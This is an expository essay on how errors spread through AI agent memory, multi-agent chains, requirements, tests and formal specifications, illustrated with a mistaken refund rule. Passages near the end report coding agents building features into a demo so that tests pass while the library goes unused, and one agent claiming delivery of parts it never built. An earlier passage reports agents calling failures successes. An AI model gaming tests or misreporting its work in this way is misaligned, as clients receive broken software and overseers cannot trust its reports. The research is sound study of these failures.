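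Suppose an agent wants to know whether a customer's invoices are due on the 15th. The likelihood ratio of a record is the probability of finding that record if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule for independent records is then

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

If the agent starts with even odds on a claim and each record supporting it has a likelihood ratio of 4, one record raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Three independent records raise them to 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. But if the agent copied the second and third records from the first, they would exist whether or not the claim was true, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the justified probability is still 80 per cent. Counting the copies as further evidence is *false corroboration*.

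The mistake could easily change what the agent does. Suppose again that a check takes two steps and a false record would waste 50 steps. If the agent is 80 per cent confident that the record is true, the check saves ten steps on average and is worth making. At 98 per cent, it saves only about one step, so a sensible agent would skip it because the check takes more steps than it saves.

An agent that merely suspects copying should also be much less confident. Assume that an independent source would give the claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false, and that copying and independence are equally likely beforehand. The combined likelihood ratio of three matching records is

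(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³) ≈ 6.3

This gives a probability of about 86 per cent, much closer to 80 than to 98. If the claim is false, the sources probably agree because of copying, since copies always agree and three independent sources would rarely agree on a falsehood.

The calculation shows what an agent is entitled to conclude, not how agents actually weigh matching records. But MemDoctor's limits suggest that the problem is real. Its checks compare an answer with what is in memory, so they pass if every record and earlier version contains the same false value. Jiang and colleagues think finding such errors probably takes a signal from outside the memory. They planted only one error at a time and didn't test copies. Other evidence gave protection in their experiment, but presumably wouldn't if it had come from the wrong record.

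To tell copies from independent records, an agent needs *provenance*, meaning information about where each record came from and what it rests on. For each record, it would have to store at least:

- the outside source, such as a particular email, file or tool result, and when the agent read it
- the identifiers of any earlier records that were in the context when it wrote the new one

The agent can then trace each of the three invoice records back to its source. If all three lead to one email, they count as one piece of evidence. If one leads to the email, one to the signed contract and one to a phone call with the customer, they may count as three.

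Wang and colleagues define parent lists of the second kind for their audit, and keep a record's identifier in the list even after the agent has deleted that record. Otherwise, deleting the original would make its copies look independent. They also warn that a parent list shows only what the agent had in its context, not what influenced it. An agent might have the old record in its context and still reread the contract, in which case the new record does add evidence, so the outside source needs a separate entry. Provenance also can't reveal everything that happened outside the store. For example, the contract and the email may both repeat one clerk's typing error.

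Some systems already store part of this information. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a store that keeps each claim's origin, supporting evidence and degree of belief. The degree of belief would still be too high if the system raised it each time it received a copy of the claim. The agent also has to follow the links from memories to their sources. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studied agents that could follow such links but could make only a limited number of checks. They frequently relied on an outdated constraint without checking the record that withdrew it. A rule for choosing which memories to check could restore accurate decisions.

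### When stored records help

Despite its title, *More Memory, Worse Agents* presents good evidence that memory helps agents. Agents with no memory succeeded on about 41 per cent of tasks on average, and agents that kept only abstractions beat the no-memory agents in all nine settings. The abstractions were harmful only in comparison with keeping logs. The paper also tested an agent with deliberately wrong skills on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. The agent succeeded on 20 per cent of the tasks with the wrong skills, about one task fewer than the 23 per cent it managed with no skills. With useful skills it succeeded on 40 per cent, about five tasks more than with none.

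*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested whether agents depend on their notes. The researchers stopped runs just after the agent's context had been replaced, copied them and changed only the notes. Erasing the notes reduced the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and by 29.4 points in a shopping environment. Swapping in notes from a different task reduced it by 11.5 points. These agents had been trained to work with notes, so others may depend on them less. Notes from the wrong task did no more harm on average than blank ones, perhaps because an agent can often see that they don't fit. The frangipani label was dangerous because it did fit the question.

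The value of memory also depends on what the agent could do without it. *REM* (2026) found that stored experience helped moderately capable coding agents but lowered the scores of the strongest ones by several points. It compared five models with only one run of each per condition, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The pattern makes sense, though, because an agent that can already solve most tasks gains less from an old example, and a misleading one can make it fail tasks it would otherwise have solved.

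Another difference is whether the stored facts stay true. *LEDGER* (2026) lists typical facts that a programming agent without memory would have to find out again or be told again, such as which database a service uses, which branch it deploys from and who is on call. Most such facts change. For facts that change, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) provisionally recommends overwriting old values rather than accumulating records, because agents that retrieve both the old and the new value sometimes choose the old one.

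Accumulating records works better for things that have already happened, because those records stay true. If a button failed at step 4, that will still be true at step 40, whereas a delivery address may have changed. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that only added to their memory with agents that rewrote it at each step. After the website had rejected an invalid action, the agents that only added to memory repeated the action 1.29 times on average, compared with 1.95 times for those that rewrote it. Rewriting had often removed the warning, which remained in only about a quarter of the rewritten memories two steps after the rejection and in fewer than 1 per cent after five.

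A record of success can mislead for the same reason. A method may have worked last week, but the agent may wrongly assume that it still works. *Experience Rot* (2026) let agents build up successful experience with a tool, then changed the tool without telling them. Experience hurt their performance mainly because they stopped checking their results, and a check would have shown them that their records were out of date. They reported failures as successes, and when the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. The experiment used single, deliberately unannounced changes and a very simple agent loop, and an instruction to check the result appears to have made a difference.

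## How a wrong plan or requirement reaches the code

Checking results is less help when the plan itself is wrong, because the agent takes its expectations from the plan.

### Plans and facts

Acting on a wrong fact often exposes it. Suppose an agent has to find out why card payments are failing in an online shop, and its notes give the wrong address for the payment server. Its next attempt to connect will probably fail with an error message that suggests the address is wrong.

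Now suppose the address is right but the plan is wrong:

1. Check that the database is running.
2. Look for failed database queries.
3. Repair them and close the ticket.

The real cause is an expired security certificate. The agent finds the database running, repairs two failed queries and closes the ticket. Everything it wrote down was true, but the plan determined where it looked and when it stopped, and no item in the plan involved the certificate.

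The repair rate r from the earlier arithmetic helps to explain the difference. The chance that a step repairs a wrong record is roughly

r = P(the step produces contrary evidence) × P(the agent acts on that evidence)

A better model mainly improves the second factor, while a wrong plan reduces the first. If only 2 per cent of the steps under a plan produce anything that contradicts it, r can't exceed 2 per cent, so in a very long run the plan affects at least 50 steps on average. This may be part of why Gemini searched for the Tea for so long.

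Wrong requirements are often harder to detect than wrong plans. Some wrong plans fail quickly because a step turns out to be impossible, and others are tested by outside events, such as the shop's next customer trying to pay by card. Software requirements often lack such a test because they define what the program should do. A crash is a fault under almost any requirement, but whether a shop should refund an order after 35 days depends on what its owner wants.

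### A refund rule that changes by one word

A *requirement* states what a system must do or a condition it must meet. A *user story* describes a feature from a user's point of view, often in the form "As a …, I want …, so that …". An *acceptance criterion* is a condition that the finished feature must meet before the client or the team accepts it. Many teams write these in the form "Given …, when …, then …".

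Suppose a shop owner writes in an email, "Customers get their money back if they ask within 30 days of delivery." The first agent in a chain turns the email into a requirement but writes "purchase" instead of "delivery", perhaps because many shops count from the purchase date. Each later agent receives only the documents that earlier agents wrote.

| Artefact | What the agent writes | What it has in its context |
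|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The system must refund an order if the customer asks within 30 days of purchase. | The client's email |
| User story | As a customer, I want a refund within 30 days of purchase, so that I can return things that don't suit me. | The requirement |
| Acceptance criterion | Given an order purchased no more than 30 days ago, when the customer asks for a refund, then the system pays it. | The requirement and the story |
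| Code | The function below | The story and the criterion |

```python
def can_refund(order, today):
    days = (today - order.purchased_on).days
    return days <= 30
```

A customer orders a coat on 1 March, receives it on 9 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. The client would pay because only 27 days have passed since delivery, but the program rejects the request because it counts 35 days from purchase.

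Only the first agent made a mistake. The user story matches the requirement, the acceptance criterion matches the story, and the code meets the criterion. A reviewer working back from the code would find nothing wrong until they compared the requirement with the client's email.

The program also gives the right answer most of the time. If delivery takes d days, it wrongly refuses requests only in the last d days of the period the client intended. For a parcel that arrives in three days, those are the last three of the 30 days, and many customers who want a refund will have asked by then.

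Correcting the word later may not be enough. If an agent designed the order database from the same requirement, it had no reason to store delivery dates. The shop would then have to get them from the courier before the program could apply the right rule to old orders.

The mistake also becomes harder to notice as it changes form. The client could easily spot it in the requirement, which is one sentence in ordinary English. The user story adds a sensible reason for having a refund period, which makes the whole sentence seem better thought out. In the code, the mistake is a field name, and the number 30 next to it is correct. The client probably can't read the code, and a programmer who can read it can't know what the email said.

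### From a wrong figure to an approved report

To measure this effect, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. Their paper, *The Hallucination Snowball*, appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They use "snowball" to mean an error that changes form as it passes between agents.

In the paper's opening example, a researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3 per cent rise. A writer agent then blames the rise on supply-chain disruption, and a reviewer agent approves the report, calling it well reasoned. The reviewer has no source documents, so it can judge only whether the report is internally consistent.

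Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 questions about company accounts, using GPT-4o mini for all four agents. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher agent's output, then checked the text at every stage in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Text checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found | Errors found by either |
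|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned the raw figures into calculations. The reviewer made little difference.

It is less clear that the errors became harder to see. All the percentages are shares of the original 346 errors, so an error counted as missed if the wrong number had dropped out of the text. It also counted as missed if it survived only in a figure calculated from it and neither check caught that figure. This second case is the change of form that Singh and Pawar have in mind. In a second experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents, only 61 per cent of the planted errors survived to the end when nobody checked the text. If a similar share survived in the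 first experiment, GPT-4o may have found more than 80 per cent of the remaining errors, which would be no decline.

The paper's escape rates also come from the second experiment. Singh and Pawar placed a gate after each of the first three agents to compare numbers with reference values and attach corrections for the next agent. The first gate missed 24.6 per cent of the errors, the second 48.3 per cent and the third 89.3 per cent.

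The paper treats these as the probabilities that an error passes from raw fact to derived figure, from derived figure to narrative, and from narrative to "invisible". It multiplies them to predict how many errors survive all three gates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6 per cent

The actual figure was 16.2 per cent. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the gates missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted a number. But multiplying the three rates is valid only if the second covers errors that escaped the first gate and the third covers errors that escaped both. All three rates are instead shares of the original 346 errors. The first gate missed about 85 errors, and the other two caught only about 5 of those. So an error that escaped the first gate had about a 94 per cent chance of escaping the other two, presumably because all three gates used the same method.

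The 89.3 per cent figure makes a late check look less effective than it is. Only about a quarter of the planted errors were still in the text when the third gate ran, and it seems to have caught over 40 per cent of those.

The paper's advice to check early still makes sense. Errors survived in 16.2 per cent of cases with a gate after each agent, and in 58.4 per cent with one check at the end. However, the final check could only report errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. For the refund rule, the equivalent of the first gate would be comparing the requirement with the client's email before anybody writes the story.

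Two other results suggest why a reviewer without the email would struggle. When Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's figures to four other models, the models caught 71 to 98 per cent of wrong percentages but only 49 to 86 per cent of wrong dollar amounts. The wrong percentages were often obviously implausible, while a wrong dollar amount could easily be right for a large company. "Within 30 days of purchase" is also plausible.

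A model rated the finished reports for internal consistency. Reports that had only a final check averaged 4.44 out of 5, while those from the chain with gates throughout averaged 3.93. But 69 per cent of the reports from the gated chain were free of planted errors, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The gates had sometimes removed a wrong number and the next agent had not replaced it with the right one, which left a gap. A reviewer that checks only for consistency may therefore prefer a false report to a true but incomplete one.

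### When every agent sees the original request

In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), errors mostly shrank along chains in which each agent received the original prompt and the full output of every agent before it. The 500 chains had two or three agents each and covered ten general topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire.

The researchers split each answer into claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them, from 0 (fully supported) to 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. From one agent to the next, 54.6 per cent of the tracked claims became better supported, and 7.3 per cent became less well supported.

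This seems to contradict Singh and Pawar, and access to the original prompt may partly explain why. However, Jamshidi and colleagues report exactly the same averages by model as by position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. The third answer may have scored better because Llama 3 wrote it, regardless of what the model had read.

Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. About 15 per cent of the tracked claims disappeared or became worse through needless correction, so some of the improvement came from making fewer claims.

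Whether a model can correct an error also depends on the topic. A model that reads a false claim about photosynthesis can correct it from what it learned in training, but no model learned this shop's refund rule in training. If the agent that wrote the refund code also had the client's email, it could check the rule against the email, but it would still have to notice the conflict. In Poikarayil and colleagues' experiment, models often gave an outdated answer even though the current fact was in the same context.

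### Missing requirements and false ones

Requirements can also fail by leaving something out. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 people who had taken a requirements course to write a short Python program with ChatGPT-4o. Half wrote a function that suggested meeting times, and half wrote one that checked whether limited resources could meet a set of requests. The researchers deliberately left several rules out of the task descriptions.

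In Onagh and Nayebi's study, one group could start prompting immediately. A second group first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third group filled in a longer template that also covered conditions that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and rules for breaking ties. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

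| Specification | Average tests failed (of 33) | Failure rate on tests for unsupported assumptions | Participants' overestimate of their score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 58% | 23 |
| Short template | 19.7 | 50% | 6 |
| Long template | 11.4 | 24% | −22 |

The long template roughly halved the number of failed tests, while the short one barely helped. People without a specification greatly overestimated how good their programs were. Those with the long template underestimated theirs, perhaps because the template had made them think of more ways their programs could fail.

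In a simple comparison, the three groups differed clearly in failed tests. After the researchers adjusted for the task and corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between the long template and no specification was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.205). Even with the long template, only 1 of 24 programs passed every test.

Specifications with acceptance criteria were associated with worse results. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that people wrote these criteria for harder specifications. A simpler explanation may be that the association mostly reflects the difference between the short-template and long-template groups. The short template had a field for acceptance criteria, but the long template, as printed in the paper, did not.

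The experiment tested missing requirements, not false ones. The hidden tests included rules that the researchers considered plausible for each task, and participants had no client to ask about them. A longer template makes people specify more of these rules instead of leaving them to the model, but it doesn't ensure that they specify the right ones.

Spelling out a false requirement could help or hurt. The agent in the refund example might have copied "purchase" into several more fields, making the mistake look better established. But the field for unusual cases might have led it to consider a customer whose parcel arrives after five weeks. That customer could never get a refund under the wrong rule, which might have prompted the agent to reread the email.

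### What the 75.3 per cent figure measures

Articles about AI programming sometimes say that a "planner-coder gap" causes 75.3 per cent of failures. This figure, from *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), measures almost the opposite of the refund problem.

Lyu and colleagues studied three systems in which one agent plans a program and another writes it. They took problems that the systems could solve, had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning, and looked for versions on which all ten attempts failed. This produced more than 700 failures. Two software developers then examined a sample of 150 by hand and sorted them by cause:

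- In 113 cases (75.3 per cent), the plan was logically correct but the code didn't carry it out properly.
- In 23 cases (15.3 per cent), the plan itself was wrong.
- In 14 cases (9.3 per cent), the original problem was ambiguous.

In the refund example, the code carries out a wrong requirement exactly. That kind of mistake could hardly appear in this sample, because the researchers began with benchmark problems whose requirements were correct by definition. The systems also used the old models GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and the percentages describe failures that the researchers provoked by rewording the problems.

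The boundary between the categories is also debatable. In one problem, the program had to "remove all duplicates" from a list, meaning remove every item that appears more than once. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, the right answer was 1, 3. The planner repeated the phrase without explaining it, and the coder kept one copy of each item, giving 1, 2, 3. Lyu and colleagues count this as a correct plan that the coder misread, but one could just as well blame the planner for passing on an ambiguous phrase.

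TestQuality, which sells test management software, has since quoted the figure out of context. It applies the figure at one point to multi-agent failures in general, and elsewhere on the same page credits it to the University of California, Berkeley, although most of Lyu's team work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

Both kinds of failure reduce the chance that a program does what the client wants. Suppose the requirement is right with probability q, and each of k later handoffs preserves its meaning with probability f. If the errors are independent and no later mistake happens to cancel an earlier one, then

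P(the program is right) = q × f^k

With q = 0.9, f = 0.9 and three handoffs, the program is right about 66 per cent of the time. Perfect handoffs would raise this only to 90 per cent. The planner-coder gap concerns f, and the refund error concerns q.

Lyu and colleagues' repair method has the same limit. It gives the system several wordings of each problem and adds a monitor agent that explains the plan to the coder and checks the code against it. In the one system for which they give a breakdown, this fixed 83.9 per cent of the planner-coder failures and 57.1 per cent of the plan errors, but none of the failures due to ambiguous problems, where the monitor had no way to find out what the person had meant.

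### Whether a later agent asks

A later agent could stop the refund error by asking the client, "Should the 30 days run from purchase or from delivery?" It might ask because the rule seems odd for goods that take weeks to arrive, or because the shop's help page gives a different rule. Another clue would be a delivery date in the existing database that the new code never uses.

There is some evidence that agents often don't ask for clarification when they should. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 run records from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification made up 6.8 per cent of the failures, and disobeying the task specification 11.8 per cent.

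In one run, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read in the app's instructions that the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask what kind of username the app expected, and the task failed after repeated attempts.

The 6.8 per cent is a share of recorded failures, not of the occasions when a question would have helped, so it doesn't show how often agents fail to ask. OpenAI's o1 assigned most of the labels and agreed well with human experts, but labelling a missing question requires a judgement about what the agent should have doubted. The runs mostly used GPT-4o and other models of that period.

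*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification, but it draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer. Neither study can therefore show how often an agent's question kept a run from failing.

Later agents may also trust what they receive too readily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a single case study in which a chain of agents had to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

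Checking against the original goal seems to help. Cemri and colleagues examined ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. It produced a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but didn't follow the rules of chess. When the researchers added a step that checked programs against the high-level objective of the task, ChatDev's success rate improved by 15.6 per cent. In the refund example, such a step would help only if it took the objective from the client's email, because the program would pass a check against the wrong requirement.

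The same problem limits how much we can expect from training agents to ask more questions. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when a requirement is vague or incomplete, but "within 30 days of purchase" is clear and complete. None of these studies measured how often agents question a requirement that is clear, plausible and false.

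## Why the test passes although the program is wrong

If no agent questions the refund rule, testing is the last chance to catch the mistake before customers do. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Whatever determines the correct result is called the *test oracle*. The oracle can be a person or an older program that people trust, but most often it is an expected answer that somebody has written into the test. In the refund example, an agent that has read the wrong requirement writes that answer.

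### A test that would reject the right program

Suppose a customer buys a lamp on 1 March. It arrives on 11 March, and the customer asks for a refund on 5 April. According to the requirement, the 30 days run from purchase, and 35 days have passed since then. The testing agent therefore expects a refusal:

```python
def test_refuses_refund_after_30_days():
    order = Order(purchased_on=date(2026, 3, 1),
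                  delivered_on=date(2026, 3, 11))
    assert can_refund(order, date(2026, 4, 5)) == False
```

The program also counts from purchase, so it refuses the refund and the test passes. But the client promised a refund within 30 days of delivery, and the lamp arrived only 25 days ago, so the shop owes the customer the money.

If somebody corrects the program to count from delivery, it grants the refund, and the test fails because it checks for a refusal. An agent working from the wrong requirement would probably leave the delivery date out of the test, in which case the corrected program would crash and the test would still fail. An agent told to make all the tests pass would then have a reason to change the program back.

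*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) describes a similar problem with a function that had to write a duration of one hour as "1h". The testing model lacked the rule that the function should leave out zeros, so its test required "1h 0m 0s". The programs were then revised to match that answer, and none of them ended up correct.

Teams often judge a set of tests by its *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. The refund function has two lines in its body and the lamp test runs both, so coverage is 100 per cent. Coverage doesn't measure whether the expected answers are right or whether the program is missing lines it needs, such as one that reads the delivery date.

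Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether the program matches its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification matches what the client wanted. The refund program passes verification because it does exactly what the requirement states. It would fail validation, but an agent can't validate the specification without the client or the client's email. A report that all tests passed usually covers only verification, but a reader can easily assume it covers both.

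### Checks that fail together

A *common-cause failure* happens when several checks fail together because they share a source of error. The refund program and its test share a requirement, so one wrong word in it makes both wrong in the same way.

Suppose a program is wrong with probability p. A share s of the errors come from a source that the test shares, and the test misses all of these. It misses the remaining errors with probability m. Then

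P(the program is wrong and passes) = p × (s + (1 − s) × m)

Suppose p, the chance that the program is wrong, is 10 per cent, and m, the chance that the test misses an error, is 20 per cent. If the program and the test share no source of error, a wrong program passes 2 per cent of the time. If half of the program's errors come from a shared source, and the test misses all of those, this rises to 6 per cent. Adding a second, equally good test that is independent of the first on the remaining errors would reduce the 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the 6 per cent only to 5.2 per cent, because both tests would miss the shared errors. Singh and Pawar's three gates for financial reports had a similar problem, since nearly every error that escaped the first gate also escaped the other two.

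Using separate authors doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One plausible reason is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle. An error in the specification could also have made all 27 programs fail together, even if each followed it correctly.

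With AI agents, a test can depend on the same error as the program in at least three ways:

- **The tests come from the wrong requirement.** This is what happened with the lamp.
- **The tests come from the wrong code.** The testing agent reads the faulty program and takes what it does as what it should do.
- **One model writes both.** Even if the tester sees neither the requirement nor the code, the model may misread the client's email in the same way twice or overlook the same unusual case.

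### Tests written after faulty code

The influence of wrong code is the best studied of these. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each task in three public collections of Python problems. They kept only programs that ran normally but gave wrong answers, and dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, because almost any test would catch them. For each task, they then picked the remaining program that failed the fewest tests.

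The models then wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

In the comparison closest to everyday use, the model wrote its tests either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. Its tests detected about 14 per cent of the faults in the same conversation and 25 per cent in the new one. All five models did better in the new conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

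In another experiment, models wrote each set of tests in a new conversation, using the description, the code or both. Tests based on the description alone detected 13.2 percentage points more faults on average than tests based on both. Adding the description to the code improved detection by only 1.9 points. Asking the models to summarise the code, reason step by step or check their tests afterwards didn't close the gap with tests based on the description alone. When asked to check its tests, Claude Haiku wrote almost twice as many but still detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

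The tests that came from the code often used revealing inputs, on which the faulty and correct programs gave different results. Tests based on the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often used such inputs least. The difference therefore probably lies in the expected answers, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check these directly. The lamp test has the same weakness. Its dates separate the two refund rules, but its expected answer is wrong. Coverage was also little help in spotting the problem in the experiment. It averaged between 95 and 99 per cent when the model had the description, with or without the code, and between 83 and 96 per cent when the model had only the code.

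The faults were deliberately hard to catch, so the detection rates of 14 and 25 per cent don't apply to ordinary bugs. The same model wrote the program and the tests in both conditions. It may have missed some faults in a new conversation because of its own blind spots, and others because they were difficult. The task descriptions were also correct. Hiding the code from an agent would not help if it wrote the tests from the wrong refund requirement.

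Precise rules may keep a tester that sees the code from being misled by it. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write tests for 24 faulty programs. With only a short task description, the model caught 7 faults without the code and none with it. When it also had a list of rules for the function, it caught all 24 with or without the code. The rules probably helped more than the descriptions in the other study because the model had to write one test for each rule, and a rule such as "an empty input is an error" leaves little doubt about the correct result, even when the code does something else.

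### Formal specifications that copy the fault

A *formal specification* states in logical notation what a program must do. Software called a verifier can then try to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, which is much stronger evidence than a few tests. But the proof is only as useful as the specification, and a model that writes the specification can also copy errors into it from faulty code.

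Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received the text of each problem with a program and had to write a specification without being told whether the program was correct.

If a specification is faithful to the problem, the verifier should reject a faulty program. The table shows how often the verifier accepted faulty programs, and how many of these acceptances came from specifications that described the faulty behaviour. In the remaining cases, the specification was too weak to rule out the fault.

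| Model | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Wrong acceptances where the specification followed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 48 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 27 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 36 of 69 |

For every model, more than half of the wrong acceptances came from specifications that matched the fault in the program. The best model had the fewest wrong acceptances, but it had the highest share from such specifications.

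Suppose a program has an even chance of being correct. With GPT-5.4-mini, the verifier accepted correct programs about 1.6 times as often as faulty ones, so by Bayes' rule an acceptance raises that chance to 61 per cent. With GPT-5.5, the chance rises to 87 per cent. Both figures are low for something that looks like a mathematical proof. A rejection is even weaker evidence, because the verifier failed to accept roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the correct programs, depending on the model.

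The classification is approximate because Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications by running them on test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement. They also switched off extended reasoning, which might have helped the models.

Having the models work out the intended behaviour from the problem text before they used the code made almost no difference by itself. The number of specifications that correctly exposed a fault rose from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. Rounds of repair raised it to 799, but the number of specifications that followed the fault didn't consistently fall. GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse, perhaps because each further round gave it another chance to fit the specification to the code.

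### Rules that a model works out for itself

If precise rules make tests better, one shortcut is to have a model write them. Haeri and Ghelichi tried this with eight small functions whose short descriptions left out some unusual cases. For example, one function had to keep a number between a lower and an upper limit, but its description didn't cover what to do if the lower limit was above the upper one. Two Claude models wrote 48 programs from these descriptions, and 30 were faulty.

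In the main experiment, tests based on hand-written rules caught all 30 faulty programs. A tester that received only the description and an instruction to cover invalid and unusual inputs caught 18. A tester that received the rules as an ordinary paragraph still caught 27, so the content of the rules mattered much more than their format.

The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to derive the rules from the descriptions. Tests based on the model's rules caught only 47 per cent of the bugs that tests based on the hand-written rules caught, and never caught the bug in the function with the two limits. The model had mostly restated what the descriptions covered, and the bugs were in what the descriptions left out.

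When the prompt asked for errors and boundary cases, the tests based on the derived rules caught every bug. But the share of tests that rejected a correct program, the false-alarm rate, rose from 0 to 33 per cent. The description didn't settle every case, and the model sometimes filled the gaps incorrectly. For instance, it treated capitals as mandatory in Roman numerals, so one test required the program to reject "iv", which it was supposed to accept.

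All the correct programs came from three of the eight functions, so a single bad rule for one of those functions could account for the 33 per cent. Without any rules, the same tester caught every bug in this experiment and raised no false alarms. The result is therefore better evidence of how a model's rules differ from a person's than of whether a good tester needs rules.

Neither prompt would help with the refund. A model that restates the requirement would repeat "purchase". A model that looks for boundary cases might guess what should happen on day 30, but it would still count the days from purchase.

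Haeri and Ghelichi also tested wrong rules, but they added each one next to the right rule. The tests still caught all 30 bugs, and 15 of the 87 tests had wrong expected answers. They conclude that mistakes in a specification don't fail silently. That may hold when the right rule is there to contradict the wrong one. In the refund documents, the wrong rule has replaced the right one, so all the tests can pass.

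### Programs written for the test

The test errors described so far came from the requirement or the program. A wrong test can also cause errors in the program, because an agent that can run the tests may write whatever code makes them pass.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot programming agent to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library. One version ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5. The researchers had 222 tests for behaviour such as sorting, selecting rows and resizing columns. Since a library does nothing visible by itself, the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use it.

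In 6 of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests, and their libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but they couldn't read the test code. In 11 of these runs, the library passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

In 7 of the 11 runs with nearly perfect scores, the agent had built at least one major feature directly into the demo, and the library's own version of that feature was unused or missing. One of these runs produced no library at all, although the agent reported that it had delivered the parts requested. The researchers confirmed the problem by disabling library code. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In another run, where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of them fail.

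A correct library would have passed all 222 of these tests, but they didn't check whether the demo used the library, so they verified only part of what the researchers had asked for. Half of the 12 runs included an instruction to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". With that instruction, the Claude agent always connected its library properly, but the GPT agent didn't in either of the runs where it used the tests.

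This was one task with 18 runs, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. The result suggests that a wrong test could do more harm than a missing one. Without the lamp test, an agent might notice the delivery date and wonder about it, but the test gives it a clear signal that refusing the refund is correct.

### What each remedy removes

The four remedies below are all useful, but they deal with different kinds of dependence:

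| Remedy | Tests from the wrong requirement | Tests from the wrong code | One model writing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written from the client's own words | removes it | removes it if the tester can't see the code | leaves it |
| Examples confirmed by a person | removes it for those examples | removes it for those examples | removes it for those examples |
| A different model as tester | leaves it | leaves it if the tester sees the code | reduces it |
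| Mutation testing | leaves it | leaves it | leaves it |

**Testing against the client's email.** If the testing agent gets the client's email instead of the requirement, it should expect a refund for the lamp. The program refuses the refund, so the test fails, and somebody has a reason to compare the requirement with the email. This works only if the agent tests an order for which the rule in the email and the rule in the requirement lead to different results. If the lamp had arrived on the day of purchase, both rules would have led to the same result.

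Choosing an input that exposes the error can be difficult even when the tester knows the right rule. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks, a rule required a size of at least 1. The tester tried 0, which the program correctly rejected, and so missed that the program wrongly accepted −1.

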